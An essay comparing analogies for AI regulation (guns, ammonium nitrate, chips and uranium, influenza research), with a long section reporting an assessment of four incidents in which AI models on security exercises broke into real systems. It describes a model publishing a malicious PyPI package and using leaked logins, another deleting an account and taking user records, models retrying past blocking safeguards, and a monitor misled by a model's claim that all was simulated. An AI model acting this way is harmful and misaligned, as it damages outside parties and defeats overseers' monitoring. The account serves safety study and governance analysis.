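In 2023, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, including a tool, a brain, an animal, a weapon and the new electricity. People who think of AI as a weapon tend to worry about terrorism and proliferation, while those who think of it as electricity focus more on industry and who will share the benefits. The choice of analogy can also decide a lawsuit. American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may get some of that protection if a court treats the chatbot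 as a kind of search engine, but may get none if the court treats it as the author of its answers.

A metaphor's influence can be modest. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read that crime was a "beast" were more likely to favour tough law enforcement than those who read that it was a "virus", but most of the "virus" group favoured it too. Popular metaphors also change quickly. Making Science Public (2025), a blog, found that most of the AI metaphors it had collected in August 2024, such as the oracle and the digital assistant, emphasised wonder and usefulness, but this emphasis had shifted little more than a year later.

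### What makes an analogy good

An argument from analogy usually starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why counting similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument. The relation "is the same colour as" among swans has the same logical structure as "is the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

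The philosopher Mary Hesse required the features shared in an analogy to be causally linked to the feature in the conclusion. This is slightly too strict. Benjamin Franklin knew of no such link when he predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning. He reasoned from twelve other similarities between lightning and laboratory electricity. Paul Bartha's test is more flexible. It requires a clear connection in the familiar case between the shared features and the conclusion, and no important difference in the new case that would break that connection.

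Guns that recognise their owner sold badly, largely because buyers distrusted the lock and could choose an ordinary gun. A company that runs its own AI model can give a safeguard to every customer at once, so the safeguard can spread without each customer choosing it. The guns' failure is stronger evidence against safeguards spreading among open-weight models, because users can choose a version without them.

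Some people argue for publishing AI models because publishing software flaws has traditionally helped defenders, who can then repair the software. But as Maas points out, the social weaknesses that AI can exploit, such as people's willingness to believe a fake video, may be much harder to repair.

A difference between the two things being compared can also strengthen a conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica but more likely to support life. Similarly, some differences between AI and guns make AI easier to control.

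### Five technologies compared

The chemical in this table is ammonium nitrate fertiliser. A hosted model is one that a company runs on its own computers.

| | Gun | Chemical | 3D printer | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | Narrow | A few | Wide, but only solid objects | Open-ended | Open-ended |
| Cost of copying | The cost of another gun | The cost of another batch | The cost of another printer, though copying a design is almost free | High, since a thief must first steal the parameters | Almost nothing |
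| Maker's power to change it after release | Little without the owner's help | None | Some, through software updates | Almost complete | None over existing copies |
| Need for scarce materials | No | No | No | Many advanced chips | Many chips to train, far fewer to run |
| Ability to refuse | None, or only to refuse the wrong person | None | Only with added software | Yes | Yes, until somebody retrains it |
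| Ability to act unprompted | No | No | No | Yes, when it works as an agent | Yes, when it works as an agent |

The rows on copying and later changes matter most once a safeguard has failed, and hosted and open-weight AI models differ greatly on both. A hosted model is like a DNA supplier, which sees every order and can refuse it. An open-weight model is more like a gun design posted on the internet, which anyone can copy or alter and its author cannot take back. A comparison between "AI" and another technology may therefore hold for only one kind of model.

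### Chips and uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many of them acknowledge large differences between the two. Nuclear weapons are one kind of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, but private companies lead AI development. Inspectors can account for uranium more easily than for software. And nothing has yet created the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that Hiroshima did about the bomb's.

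Some proposals would control advanced chips the way governments control nuclear material. Controls on nuclear material work because nobody can make a bomb without it, and similarly, nobody can train a leading AI model without many of the specialised chips on which Aguirre's plan relies. Chips are harder to detect, though, because they are not radioactive. The comparison also fails once a model exists. Every new bomb needs more nuclear material, but *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that AI models spread cheaply after somebody releases their parameters.

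Hatz argues that nuclear history is useful even where the technologies differ, partly because it contains warnings. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One of the works she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that locked in one country's lead would probably meet the same objection. Soviet spies also stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, so it would be risky to postpone AI safety research in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals far behind. These lessons seem sound because they depend on how rival governments behave, which has probably changed less than the technology, but they don't justify copying nuclear institutions for AI.

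### What a company can see and correct

Unlike a gunmaker, which cannot watch its guns in use, a company that hosts a model can record what the model does. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, many of them from testing and training, for cases where a model had reached the internet and done harm. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed.

After an AI incident, investigators can also return to the moment before the harmful action, change one detail, and run the model many times to see whether it acts differently. These replays are imperfect because investigators have to simulate how other computers would have responded, but nobody can replay a shooting or an explosion at a chemical plant. If investigators find a remedy, the company can give it to every customer.

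A chatbot can also base its response on what somebody has asked for, what they said earlier and how much harm an answer could do. No gun on sale can do this, and even one that recognises its owner does not check what the owner is aiming at. The comparison with pens therefore fails for visibly dangerous requests, because a pen cannot respond to what somebody writes. It works much better for requests that look harmless, such as one for an ordinary-looking phishing email.

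### Behaviour that nobody specified

Other differences make AI harder to design safely. If a pistol goes off when someone drops it, an engineer can look for the part that failed and redesign it. Developers train an AI model rather than design its behaviour part by part, and they find out how it behaves largely by testing it.

Tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. A pistol's maker can list most of the ways an owner might carry, drop or fire it, but the maker of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses, let alone every combination of instructions, tools and faults that the model might encounter. Anthropic, for example, had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its intended limits. Several models then faced much the same situation because of a configuration mistake.

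### Four break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which requires it to break into a fictional organisation's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. An outside company had built the exercises and accidentally left them connected to the internet. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

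In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. All of them probably belonged to security firms that examine new software, but one leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. It wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it acknowledged that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent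 of its actions.

In replays from just before Mythos 5 committed to the plan, stronger hints that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still went ahead with the plan about as often. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

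The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. It made this mistake about the same company in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded users' records and deleted an account. An unreleased research model carefully tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped after recognising a real company's name, but when the run was replayed from that point, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up, but the command for giving up did not work. The model carried on and eventually broke into somebody else's machine.

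In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think they were attacking a simulation. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own accounts. It now blamed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing) and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate.

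In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar draws the same lesson from the July disclosure as from the break-in at Hugging Face, which he considered mainly a failure of containment. Anthropic agrees that properly isolated tests would have prevented these incidents. But isolation alone is not enough, because many customers need agents that can use the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

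### Neither misuse nor an ordinary accident

Nobody misused these models. The testers had every right to run them and wanted them to attack only a fictional target.

The incidents were accidents in the sense that no person intended the harm, but unlike a dropped pistol or a leaking pipe, an AI model can respond to a safeguard by trying another action. In a few replays, Anthropic added a program that blocks dangerous actions, and Mythos 5 often responded by trying something similar, which the program blocked again. Safeguards for AI therefore have to anticipate repeated attempts, which makes them more like a plant's protection against burglars than its protection against leaks.

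A model's reasoning can also mislead the system that monitors it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1 per cent of what Mythos 5 did, because the model had written that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. McDermid and colleagues warned about this kind of common failure, in which the model's judgement and the monitor both fail because of the same bad argument. The filters on one of Anthropic's public models, however, would have blocked all three incidents that the company studied in depth.

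AI may be more like a reckless contractor than a gun. A contractor who demolishes the wrong house takes a series of deliberate steps that cause harm the client did not ask for, and clearer instructions might have prevented it. Clearer instructions did help with Opus 4.7. In replays, the model kept interacting with the real company's system about 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 23 per cent when the system displayed a notice forbidding access and zero when the operator forbade it.

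But a contractor would probably remember an instruction for longer than an AI model would. When investigators reminded Mythos 5 to keep to the systems named in its task, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before the decision, but only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. Copies of one model can also all make the same mistake, whereas contractors tend to make different ones.

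Training can reduce this behaviour. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. It trained a second version without those tasks and with a penalty for unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

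Newer models do better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly writing that the setting was simulated, so their figures may overstate how harmfully they would behave in real systems. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, which had been declining in its models before anyone there tracked it closely. Nobody had been trying to fix it, so it could presumably return unintentionally too.

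AI's future mistakes may extend beyond computers. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes AI systems that design experiments and carry them out with laboratory robots, and warns that these systems could connect automated reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

### Lessons from influenza research

Biologists have also done research that can be dangerous before anybody misuses the results. In 2005, scientists reconstructed the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. A few years later, others altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Both groups said their work would help protect the public, although the first group added this justification only in a late revision of its paper. Critics doubted that the benefits were worth the risk of creating a pandemic virus. The US government paused funding for some research of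 this kind until 2017, when it adopted a framework for reviewing such projects.

Dual-use research of concern is research whose results somebody could directly use to harm public health, the environment or national security. Some ethicists would put work on language models in this category, but would exclude things that cannot do harm on a large scale, such as kitchen knives. They think biology is a better comparison for language models than nuclear weapons, because a bomb requires rare materials and a large government effort, while standard parts and cheaper tools have made both biological engineering and language models accessible to much smaller groups.

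They take from biology the idea of assessing research for possible abuse before releasing the results. For AI, this would mean standard tests for deliberate misuse, independent testers who look for unintended harm, and publication of their findings. The proposal would also divide responsibility among the people who train, adapt, sell and use a model, instead of holding its original developer responsible for everything. Assessing research early seems sensible in both fields, because Korzekwa's point about harm during development also applies to viruses.

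The American guidance asked biologists to imagine very unlikely but still believable scenarios, which was hard to do in practice. Experts never agreed on how useful the influenza experiments were, and the benefits of a general-purpose model are even harder to estimate.

The comparison with influenza research is weakest on enforcement. Governments could restrict that research because they were funding it. Private companies fund most of the leading AI research, so a freeze on government grants would barely affect it. To stop a dangerous project at a private company, a government would probably need a law that applied regardless of who funded the work.
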